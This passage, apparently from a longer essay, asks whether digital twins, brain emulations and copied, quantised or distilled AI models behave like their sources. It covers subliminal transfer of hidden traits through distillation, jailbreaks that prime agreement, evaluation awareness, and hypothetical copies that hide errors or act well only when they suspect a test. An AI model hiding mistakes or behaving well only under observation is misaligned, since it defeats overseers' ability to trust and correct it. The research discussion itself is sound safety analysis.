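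The twins' answers were 74.8 per cent accurate, where 100 per cent means no difference from the person's answer and 0 means the largest difference the scale allows. The same model scored 74.6 per cent with only demographic facts and 73.4 per cent with no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent. The correlation between people and their twins, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged about 0.20. It was 0.15 with only demographic facts and 0.08 with no information.

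A correlation of 0.20 means that a twin's answer accounts for 4 per cent of the variance between people and narrows the range of likely answers by about 2 per cent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noise in people's answers limits how well any twin can do. This noise is part of the reason the correlation is so low, but it can't be the main reason, because a perfect twin could still reach a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, if only half of the variance in an answer were stable.

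Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low, as an invented example with four people shows. Each person and their twin rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The person's answer comes first and the twin's second.

| | "I enjoy travelling" | "I trust strangers" | "I might take a bribe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7, 6 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Bruno | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Carla | 6, 5 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |
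| David | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Average | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

The averages match exactly, and every answer is within one point of the truth, which is an accuracy of 83 per cent. The correlation between each person's three answers and their twin's is 1, because everybody likes travel more than bribes and the twins' answers follow the same order. But if we compare the four people on one statement at a time, the correlation is 0. Anna is the most open to bribes and David the least, yet their twins give the same answer about bribery, so the twins would not help an employer decide which of the two to trust.

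Peng and colleagues note that Park's team reported much higher correlations partly because it calculated them across questions for each person. The revised paper contains a real case like the one in the table. Simulations built from demographic facts correlate at 0.73 with participants' scores on five personality traits, but their average error is no smaller than the error from predicting the sample average for every participant.

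That explains only part of Park's success. When given interviews and surveys, the model agreed with the person it was imitating on 73 per cent of questions and with a generic simulation, given no personal facts, on only 64 per cent. When given demographic facts alone, it was closer to the generic simulation. So the twins built from interviews and surveys did capture something particular to the person. Their task may also have been easier, since the survey questions were on topics close to the material they had received, while Peng's team deliberately chose new studies in many fields. The models differed too, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

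Language models can also be used to predict the answers of groups, which might be useful to a polling company, though the director isn't trying to predict a population. The average answer of Peng's twins differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which makes it roughly as informative as asking ten people. Other methods do better without imitating any individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system trained without interviews or individual records. On new questions from familiar types of survey, about 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 per cent for a forecast that used the national figures for every group.

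Even good twins tend to be closer to average than the people they imitate. On the survey questions, answers from Park's best simulations had 87 per cent of the spread of real people's answers. If the spread of a bell-curve trait shrinks by this much, people more than three standard deviations above the original average become almost five times rarer. An imitation of the engineer would therefore probably be less unusual in its honesty than she was.

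### A model trained on ten million choices

A model could also learn from what people did instead of what they said about themselves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than nearly all the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also made good predictions when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

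Critics doubt that Centaur makes its choices the way people do. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues gave it memory tasks in which it could recall far longer strings of digits than any ordinary person can. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to choose one particular option every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often went on choosing what people had chosen under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices and was using them regardless of the instructions.

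Despite these failures, Centaur is still useful for the purpose its builders tested. It may predict what the next participant will choose in a familiar kind of experiment better than any existing theory. But the altered instructions are a small example of distribution shift, and Centaur failed on them even though it predicts human choices better than psychologists' own theories. This resembles what happens when Block's machine reaches the end of its list, except that Centaur keeps giving answers that look reasonable.

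### How small errors become large ones

Most tests of Centaur supplied a participant's real earlier choices before each prediction, so a wrong prediction had no effect on later ones. An imitation that works by itself has to continue from its own mistakes. If the imitation of the engineer once leaves an error unreported for a week, her emails will contain no example of how to own up late, because she always reported her errors at once.

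Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T steps, and each step can go well or badly. A copy disagrees with its demonstrator in a share ε of the situations that the demonstrator met. After the first disagreement, the copy may be in unfamiliar territory, where nothing limits its errors. Ross and Bagnell proved that the copy's expected number of extra bad steps is at most

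T²ε.

With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000 bad steps. A task of 1,000 steps can't have more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The worst case could happen if a copy always made a mistake at the first of 1,000 steps but agreed with the demonstrator in the other 999 situations. Its error rate would be one in 1,000, yet it would go wrong immediately every time and might never recover. If the copy instead has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, independent of earlier steps, it has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake over the 1,000 steps. If every mistake ruins all the later steps, about 368 of the 1,000 will go badly on average.

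Language models have a weakness of roughly this kind. Marks and colleagues explain that some attacks on AI assistants work by making the reply to a harmful request begin with words of agreement. After that opening, a helpful continuation is more likely than a refusal, so the model carries on. They also report that emotional conversations can make a model drift from its usual character. Similarly, one compliant sentence to a client could lead the engineer's imitation to sign a report that she would have refused to sign.

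Many mistakes are recoverable, however, and the bound is then much lower. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a method in which the copy acts during training, the demonstrator says what she would have done in each situation it reaches, and the copy trains on these answers as well. If a demonstrator who took over after a mistake could always limit the damage to u bad steps, the bound becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the copy itself reaches. With u = 5 and the same figures as before, the bound is five bad steps instead of 1,000. If some mistakes can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the old one. The method also requires running the copy and having a living engineer correct it.

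Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that a copy can sometimes avoid the growth with T without any such corrections. The simplest case explains why. Suppose the demonstrator always follows one fixed rule, and the learner knows that it is among a million candidates. The learner watches n complete tasks and picks any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule that departs from the demonstrator's in a share δ of tasks has only a (1 − δ)ⁿ chance of surviving. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the chosen rule departs from hers in at most

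ln(1,000,000 / 0.05) / n ≈ 16.8 / n

of all tasks. After 1,000 demonstrations this is 1.7 per cent, whether each task has ten steps or 10,000. Longer tasks bring more chances to go wrong, but they also reveal more about the rule.

The engineer's imitation would probably not meet the guarantee's conditions. Her own rule has to be among the candidates, and the imitation needs more demonstrations if she sometimes acts differently in the same situation. Each complete task also counts as only one piece of evidence. If she finished 300 projects in her career, the limit is 5.6 per cent of projects, even with only a million candidate rules, and a neural network can represent vastly more. The new tasks must also come from the same source as the old ones. The bound would cover another project at her old firm, with the same colleagues and inspectors, but not the first project that the imitation had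 to do alone.

Richer data might make people easier to imitate. Mineault and colleagues discuss fine-tuning AI systems on recordings of brain activity, in the hope that they will generalise more like people. Recordings would also narrow the gap between predicting the engineer and being her. A model given only her emails has to infer what she was thinking, and may do so by methods quite unlike hers. If it also received enough of her brain activity to determine her next decision, reproducing the steps that led to it might be the easiest way to predict her. But a recording made just before she acted might already contain the decision, and a model could more simply learn to read it off without learning how she made it.

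## Copied, compressed and distilled AI models

The firm's imitation of the engineer is a language model, so it is far easier to copy than she is. Suppose it has worked under supervision for a year and behaved well. It is now a source with its own record. The firm could duplicate its file on rented computers, shrink it to fit on a laptop, or use its answers to train a smaller model. In each case, the director would like to rely on that record instead of starting again.

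### The same weights, run twice

Two runs of the same file can give different answers, usually because developers want them to. The program picks each word-piece (a word or part of one) by a weighted random draw, called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier pieces. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable piece, so the same question should always get the same answer.

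In practice it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. As in repeated training runs, the cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 has the same result. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

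A language model's answer to one user can depend on how busy the server is. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and it divides up its sums differently depending on the batch's size, which changes the order of addition. Many engineers had blamed graphics processors for this variation, because their cores may finish their work in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab found that, when running a language model, these processors normally repeat a calculation exactly if everything sent to them is the same.

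To measure the effect, the lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and let it write 1,000 word-pieces each time. It got 80 different answers. They first differed at the 103rd piece, where 992 answers went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, has built on this work.

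Small chances of a difference add up over a long answer. If each word-piece independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of differing between two runs, two answers of 1,000 pieces are identical with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The Feynman answers matched less often. The most common appeared 78 times, so two picked at random had less than an 8 per cent chance of being the same.

Most of these differences would not matter to the director. A small rounding error can reverse the ranking of two word-pieces only if their probabilities were almost equal. If the imitation gave refusal a probability of 98 per cent when a client asked for a false report, a duplicate at zero temperature will also refuse, unless earlier differences have changed the conversation. If it gave refusal 50.1 per cent and agreement 49.9, a busy server might be enough to make the duplicate agree. The written record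 would contain a refusal in both cases, so the director should ask for the probabilities behind the imitation's past decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

### The same weights on another server

A model's weights need a program to run them, and that program can have faults of its own. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made the company's Claude models worse in August and early September of that year. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load, it affected 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally gave high probabilities to word-pieces that made no sense in context, so a user writing in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply.

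The last bug was the hardest to find. A shortcut for picking the most probable word-pieces sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The errors also depended on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic tested its changes before releasing them widely, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Such a recovery may be good enough in a conversation, but one unnoticed wrong digit in a load calculation could be disastrous.

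Open-weight models are even more exposed to such faults, because many companies run the same file with different software. One example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which is strong at making tool calls, or structured requests to other programs, such as a web search. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran K2 on vLLM, an open-source serving program, and compared it with Moonshot's own service on a standard set of about 4,000 requests.

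| Where K2 ran | Tool calls attempted | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, at first | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

The account also gives 971 as the number of valid calls after the repairs. Two faults in vLLM, neither related to the model's weights, caused early failures. In most cases, vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so K2 continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to the user. In some other requests, vLLM replaced an empty message with a fragment of computer notation, which disrupted the model's responses.

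Some of the invalid calls that remained were to tools that the user had mentioned earlier but was no longer offering. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools on offer. vLLM had no such component. An investigator who saw 1,286 valid calls and no invalid ones might have wrongly concluded that K2 had learned never to call a tool it hasn't been given, when the service was preventing those calls.

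Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it tested various providers and found "widespread" differences from its own service. Some came from the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot now publishes tests for comparing a provider with the official service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of one of these tests, sends the provider the same prompts and checks whether the model calls tools when it did on Moonshot's service. Such tests require a running copy. Beforehand, the director can insist on the serving program, settings and filters that the imitation had during its good year, since all of them together produced its record.

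### Compressed copies

The firm may want to run the imitation on laptops at building sites, but the full file would not fit on them. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Storing a weight in four bits instead of 16 reduces the number of values it can take from 65,536 to 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.437 is rounded to 0.4. At four bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 50 gigabytes instead of 200.

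Rounding errors from quantisation are permanent, whereas those on a busy server vary from run to run. If the imitation was almost evenly divided between signing and refusing, the server's errors might lead it to sign one day and refuse the next. Quantisation might permanently tip it towards signing, and every laptop with the compressed file would have the same fault.

Average scores can easily hide changes in a copy's behaviour. Suppose the original answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed copy gets 40 of those wrong but correctly answers 40 that the original missed. Both score 90 per cent, although 80 answers have changed between right and wrong. That may be acceptable in a test of general knowledge. But if the questions were dangerous requests that the models should refuse, the copy would comply with 40 that the original refused, and a firm could not have predicted this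 from the original's score. It would need to compare the two models answer by answer.

Short tests can also make a compressed copy look better than it is. Moonshot AI's checks include mathematics problems with very long answers because these catch damage from quantisation "that short benchmarks hide". If compression changes one word-piece in 1,000, about 95 per cent of answers with 50 pieces stay the same, but only about one in 22,000 answers with 10,000 pieces does. Most of the changes may be harmless, but an early error in a long calculation can make everything after it wrong. A compressed copy is therefore unlikely to meet Ceragioli and Primiero's highest grade of trustworthiness, which requires exactly the same probabilities as the original's.

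### A love of owls in a list of numbers

A firm that copies a model by distillation chooses the questions, reads the teacher's answers and can discard any it doesn't like before the student learns from them. This seems to give the firm more control over what the copy inherits, but Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that it may not be enough.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. The teacher might receive "378, 232, 489, 550" and add three more numbers. The researchers discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl more often than it had before fine-tuning. The effect also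 appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and a teacher could also pass on misaligned behaviour.

Fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher. To check this, later researchers trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, and these students did not acquire the trait. Cloud and colleagues also tested whether particular numbers were a code for "owl". They shuffled the numbers among all of a teacher's replies, which kept every number but broke up the sequences, and the effect became much weaker.

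When the teacher and student were built on different original models, the preference for owls mostly failed to pass between them. A different model should have been able to pick up a subtle hint about owls in the lists of numbers, but the lists seemed to affect only models closely related to the teacher. A person reading the lists would have found nothing suspicious, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by its meaning may not control which traits a student inherits.

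The firm could therefore pass a flaw from one model to another without any sign of it in the training data. Suppose the imitation tends to hide its errors, and its supervisors have never noticed. The firm has it write thousands of routine tables of loads, checks that every figure is correct, and trains a second model on them. If both models were built on the same base model, the second might also learn to hide its errors, even though the tables contain none.

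### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher's training changes its weights only slightly, a small step by the student towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was. This holds whatever inputs the student trains on.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its liking for owls is a + b, and the number it writes is 3a − b. The teacher learns to like owls, which raises its number from 0 to 2. The student then trains until it also writes 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the number, so a rises three units for every unit b falls.

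| | a | b | Number written | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher after learning to like owls | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Student after copying the number | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Another student's starting point | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| That student after copying the number | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 |

The student that shares the teacher's starting point develops a slight preference for owls, although it copied only a number and one of its weights moved away from the teacher's. The other student has to lower its number to match the teacher's, and its preference for owls weakens.

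The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let J record how strongly each weight affects each output that the student copies. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same weights and reduces its squared error takes a step in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

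Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, because a square can't be negative. If the teacher's change was one small training step towards a preference for owls, the student's step either increases its own preference for owls or has no effect on it.

Real training takes many steps, but the theorem's guarantee covers only the first. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied multi-step training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55 per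 cent of real digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Results ranged from 26 to 76 per cent over 100 runs, so knowing that the skill would transfer would not have been enough to predict how much of it a given student would acquire.

At most training steps, the direction that brought the student closer to the teacher's three meaningless outputs also slightly improved its recognition of digits. The two directions were almost at right angles, but the small overlap added up over many steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap from every step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, yet it matched the three outputs just as well as before. Comparing the two kinds of student on the task they had trained for would have shown no difference between them, although only one kind could recognise digits.

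### Which traits pass, and to which models

Language models are much larger than this network, and researchers disagree about how the effect works in them and how robust it is. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a particular direction. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they cancelled that shift in the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent cats by different directions, which would explain why a student with a different base model usually doesn't pick up the preference.

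This account also offers a way to forecast a copy's behaviour from its source, which the director has been looking for. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues pushed the original model's activity in the relevant direction and measured how often it then named that animal. These rates correlated at 0.75 with how often students named the animal after training on a teacher's numbers. For four animals, including rabbits and frogs, the push had no effect, and none of those preferences passed to a student. But the method works only for a trait that somebody has already thought of testing, and the firm in the example doesn't know that its imitation hides errors.

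Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. Preferences transferred best when the correction was of medium size, and not at all when the researchers retrained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student, based on a Qwen model, was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal under the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers, compared with about 1 per cent under a prompt that called it Qwen.

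Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Accidental transmission is therefore less of a concern, since many student models will inherit nothing. But the instability also makes testing harder, because a trait that appears under one set of instructions and disappears under another is easy to miss.

Later work has challenged the claims about retraining all the weights and about teacher and student needing the same starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used Pythia, a set of small models that includes versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. Preferences passed from teacher to student even when the researchers retrained all the weights. They also passed between versions that differed in both starting weights and data order, though usually much more weakly. The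 table shows how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical increase in those students' probability of naming it.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control (per cent) | Typical increase among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
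| Data order, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

These figures come from very small models with a preference for a particular animal, and some of the strongest transfers between different models came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. A close relationship between the models still looks like the main risk factor, but a firm can't rule out the transfer of traits just by choosing a student from another model family. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

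Tang and colleagues also found that a teacher's behaviour does not fully predict what it will pass on. They gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that expressed it, either at the beginning of each document or at the end. They then used a form of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its chosen words. Both kinds of teacher were about equally biased when tested, but those trained with the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it. To predict what a student will inherit, an investigator may therefore need to know how the teacher acquired its traits as well as what they are.

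It is not certain that student models inherit their teachers' preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual teachers all like the thing being tested, such as owls, so a student might be picking up only the concept of an owl and not the liking for it. If so, a teacher that strongly dislikes falsified calculations might produce a student preoccupied with falsifying them.

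Some new methods search the student's weights for inherited traits instead of questioning the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) trains the same base model separately on different sets of training data from one teacher, then compares the changes in the weights. The changes needed for a particular task vary from set to set, but the change that carries the teacher's hidden trait stays nearly the same, so the method can find it without anyone guessing what the trait is. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* tries to name the trait by comparing the student's weight changes with directions that represent words in the base model. The director would have good reason to want both checks before he let a distilled copy work with a client.

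### Letting one model's tests count for another

Regulators also have to decide when evidence about one model can be applied to another. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) allows this when a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. How sound the inference is depends on what connects the two models.

Suppose a developer has run 30,000 tests on the reference model without a single dangerous answer. If the tests are independent and typical of real use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such answers is below about one in 10,000. The developer then runs 300 of the same tests on the new model and again finds no dangerous answers. By themselves, these 300 tests can't rule out a rate as high as one in 100, so the claim that the two models are similarly safe rests almost entirely on how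 the new one was made.

If the new model is a duplicated file with the same serving program, settings and filters, the 30,000 tests are nearly as good as tests of the new model. Changing the server makes them less informative, as K2's missing Enforcer shows, although the developer can list what has changed and test those parts. For a compressed model, the developer would need to repeat the dangerous requests and compare the answers one by one, especially where the original only narrowly refused. A distilled student can match its teacher on every question in its training data and still differ from it elsewhere, so a safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student. The student may also have copied an undiscovered fault from its teacher, so the developer should test it as a new model.

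## When the copy lives in different circumstances

The director's last premise is that the copy's circumstances will be enough like the engineer's. This could be false even if the laboratory's scan missed nothing, the computer has no faults, and the program starts out exactly like the engineer in everything that affects what she does.

Speed alone could greatly change a copy's circumstances. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, and estimates in the *Introduction* that the typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed. At that rate, if a client took an hour to answer a question, the engineer's emulation would wait about six weeks. A supervisor who checked in once a day would seem to come about every two years and nine months.

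The table lists this change and five others. The effects are possibilities, not forecasts.

| What is new for the copy | What it might bring out at once | What it might produce in time |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks much faster than people | Carelessness when nobody is checking | Habits too fixed to change |
| It exists in many instances | Leaving a check to the other copies | More loyalty to the copies than to clients |
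| Others can pause, reset or edit it | Boldness, because there is a backup | Whatever values an editor puts in |
| It depends on an owner | Silence when honesty could mean deletion | Obedience as a habit |
| It has lost its body, family and home | Impatience that company used to hold in check | Indifference to people who have bodies |
| It knows that it is a copy | Good conduct only when it suspects a test | A new view of what it owes the engineer's friends |

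The effects in the middle column would come from dispositions the engineer already had, even if nothing in her life had triggered them. Those in the last column would come from new dispositions. An investigator who could run the program could tell the two apart by giving the same temptation to many fresh copies and to many that had worked for a year. If the fresh copies hid a mistake as often as the experienced ones, the engineer would probably have hidden it too in their position. If only the experienced copies hid it, the year had changed them.

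The director can't do this, but he can use the distinction to decide what to look for. If the disposition is hidden, he can search the engineer's record for times she faced similar pressure, such as a manager's threat to dismiss her. If the disposition doesn't exist yet, he would need to know how minds change under conditions no human has lived in.

### What a perfect copy may do

A perfect emulation only has to act as the engineer would if she were running as a computer program, without an office or a body. If she discovered that she was software, she might refuse to work until she had spoken to her sister, or start trying to improve her own code, and neither would show that the scan was faulty.

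This allowance is reasonable, but it means that the engineer's ordinary record is no longer enough to predict what the copy will do. Suppose two engineers have both reported every mistake they made, one because people could be hurt, and the other because mistakes in buildings usually come to light and engineers who hide them lose their licences. Their emulations learn that they have no licence to lose and that the owner can delete any log. The first keeps reporting and the second stops, and each does what its source would have done in that situation. If the director's program stopped reporting, the laboratory would find it hard to tell whether it had copied the engineer badly or had copied her accurately but misunderstood why she reported her mistakes.

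The record is still a good guide wherever the engineer's reasons for acting would be the same. Her emulation will probably check a beam as she did, since beams still behave the same way. The director should be less sure about anything the engineer did out of fear, affection or tiredness.

Fear of death is one example. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's suggestion that an emulation might risk its life, be destroyed and be restored from a backup without its latest memories. The engineer may have been cautious on building sites partly because she feared for her own safety. A copy with a backup has less reason for that fear, but the people under the bridge still depend on its caution because they have no backup.

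### Copies that are loyal to one another

Some new behaviour would arise in groups of copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's aims. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Members of Shulman's groups would consent to this, whereas emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape.

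Some people may already have the attitudes this requires. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He adds that the groups could strengthen such attitudes by experimenting with how they educate their own members, which would create dispositions as well as reveal them.

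His most alarming example is a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but it might be no worse than the usual daily deletions for a group of copies that could soon replace its losses.

If a group's members all start from the same saved copy of one person and are deleted before their values can drift, someone who had watched a few of them would know a lot about the rest. But the original person never belonged to a group that could lose nine-tenths of its members and carry on, so her loyalty to a firm or a family would be weak evidence of what the group might do.

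Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are expensive to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily be merged again, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits at less cost, although he accepts that copies trained together would coordinate a little better. If he is right, the engineer's copies would be more like former classmates than an army. The extreme cases would then be less likely, but the director would also learn less about the other copies by watching one.

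### Owners, and the copies they keep

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) points out that humans would at first control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. Unless law or morality stopped them, they could copy docile people and treat the copies as slaves. An owner could make a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved, and then use the results against all the other copies.

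Hanson agrees that slavery is possible but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit in owning slaves. That would reduce the number of owners, but it wouldn't protect a copy that already had one. When the engineer reported the mistake that lost her firm a contract, the worst the firm could do was fire her, whereas her emulation might be reporting a mistake to someone who could switch it off.

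Owners would also decide whom to copy. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, able and focused workaholics who remember having agreed to their jobs. In another post for Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, who would serve without complaint and have little life outside work. He thinks this would make most of Hanson's detailed picture roughly the opposite of the truth. On either view, the emulations would be unusual people, so what is true of humans on average would be a poor guide to them.

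Selection can also change the copies of a single person, even if their owner edits none of them and doesn't intend the change. Shulman describes owners who educate thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Suppose an owner lets 100 copies of the engineer work separately for a year and keeps only the most profitable. The best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If profit correlates at 0.2 with a readiness to hide mistakes, the copy he keeps will on average be half a standard deviation (0.2 × 2.5) readier to hide them than the average copy. If he makes 100 copies of that one, lets them diverge as much as the first 100 did and repeats the selection, the expected shift after four rounds in total is two standard deviations.

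### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation that has undergone far more than selection. They use the example to argue that making such a mind safe could mean wronging it terribly, but the emulation is also a copy whose behaviour would not match any source's record.

A company called OpenMind builds the emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers, and sets many of her parameters to averages across their brains. At first she is barely coherent. After trial-and-error adjustments over the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and after another million years or so it becomes consistent. The company then puts her through staged situations, including some in which she believes she has escaped. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, alters her parameters and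 tests her again. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. In the last stage before her full release, the company runs about 10 billion subjective years of further tests, spread over many copies.

A biography of any one volunteer would be nearly useless for predicting Emma's behaviour, because she was not copied from any single person's brain and the company has since removed the traits it noticed and disliked. Which traits remain depends on its tests, and Bradley and Saad point out that Emma might behave well in them simply to get released.

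Repeated testing can make this problem worse. Suppose that of 100,000 altered versions of Emma, 1,000 are honest, 100 behave well only when they suspect a test, and the rest fail openly. If the suspicious versions always recognise the tests, 1,100 versions pass and one in 11 of them is pretending, up from one in 1,000 before the tests. The proportion of pretenders among those that pass depends on how often the alterations produce each kind of mind, which the volunteers' lives can't reveal.

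Bradley and Saad don't present Emma as typical, and the director's program comes from one woman's brain. But a laboratory that adjusted the engineer's emulation forty times, until it gave reassuring answers in interviews, would have begun to do what was done in Emma's case.

### AI models that suspect a test

Whether a copied mind would recognise a test is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it in language models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model tested scored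 highest.

In a separate experiment, six of the models described real coding sessions as tests in about half of their answers. Style also influenced them, since all six judged sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. A good score may therefore reflect familiarity with how different models write as well as an understanding of what a test is.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell test prompts from real ones when asked, not whether they act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the distinction is also present inside models when nobody asks, since a simple statistical method could separate the two kinds of prompt using the internal activity of six models. For evidence about conduct, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to being tested, and the models'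 safety-related behaviour changed. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning a possible test 20 per cent of the time to 80 per cent during its training. So a tendency to look out for tests can grow during training, as it might have in Emma.

A copy that suspects it is in a simulation could behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Hanson predicts that emulations in strange situations will suspect a simulation and be especially loyal, in case their employers are watching. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An emulated engineer who mistook a real bridge for an exercise might approve a shortcut she would never have allowed on site.

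### Models told that they are playing themselves

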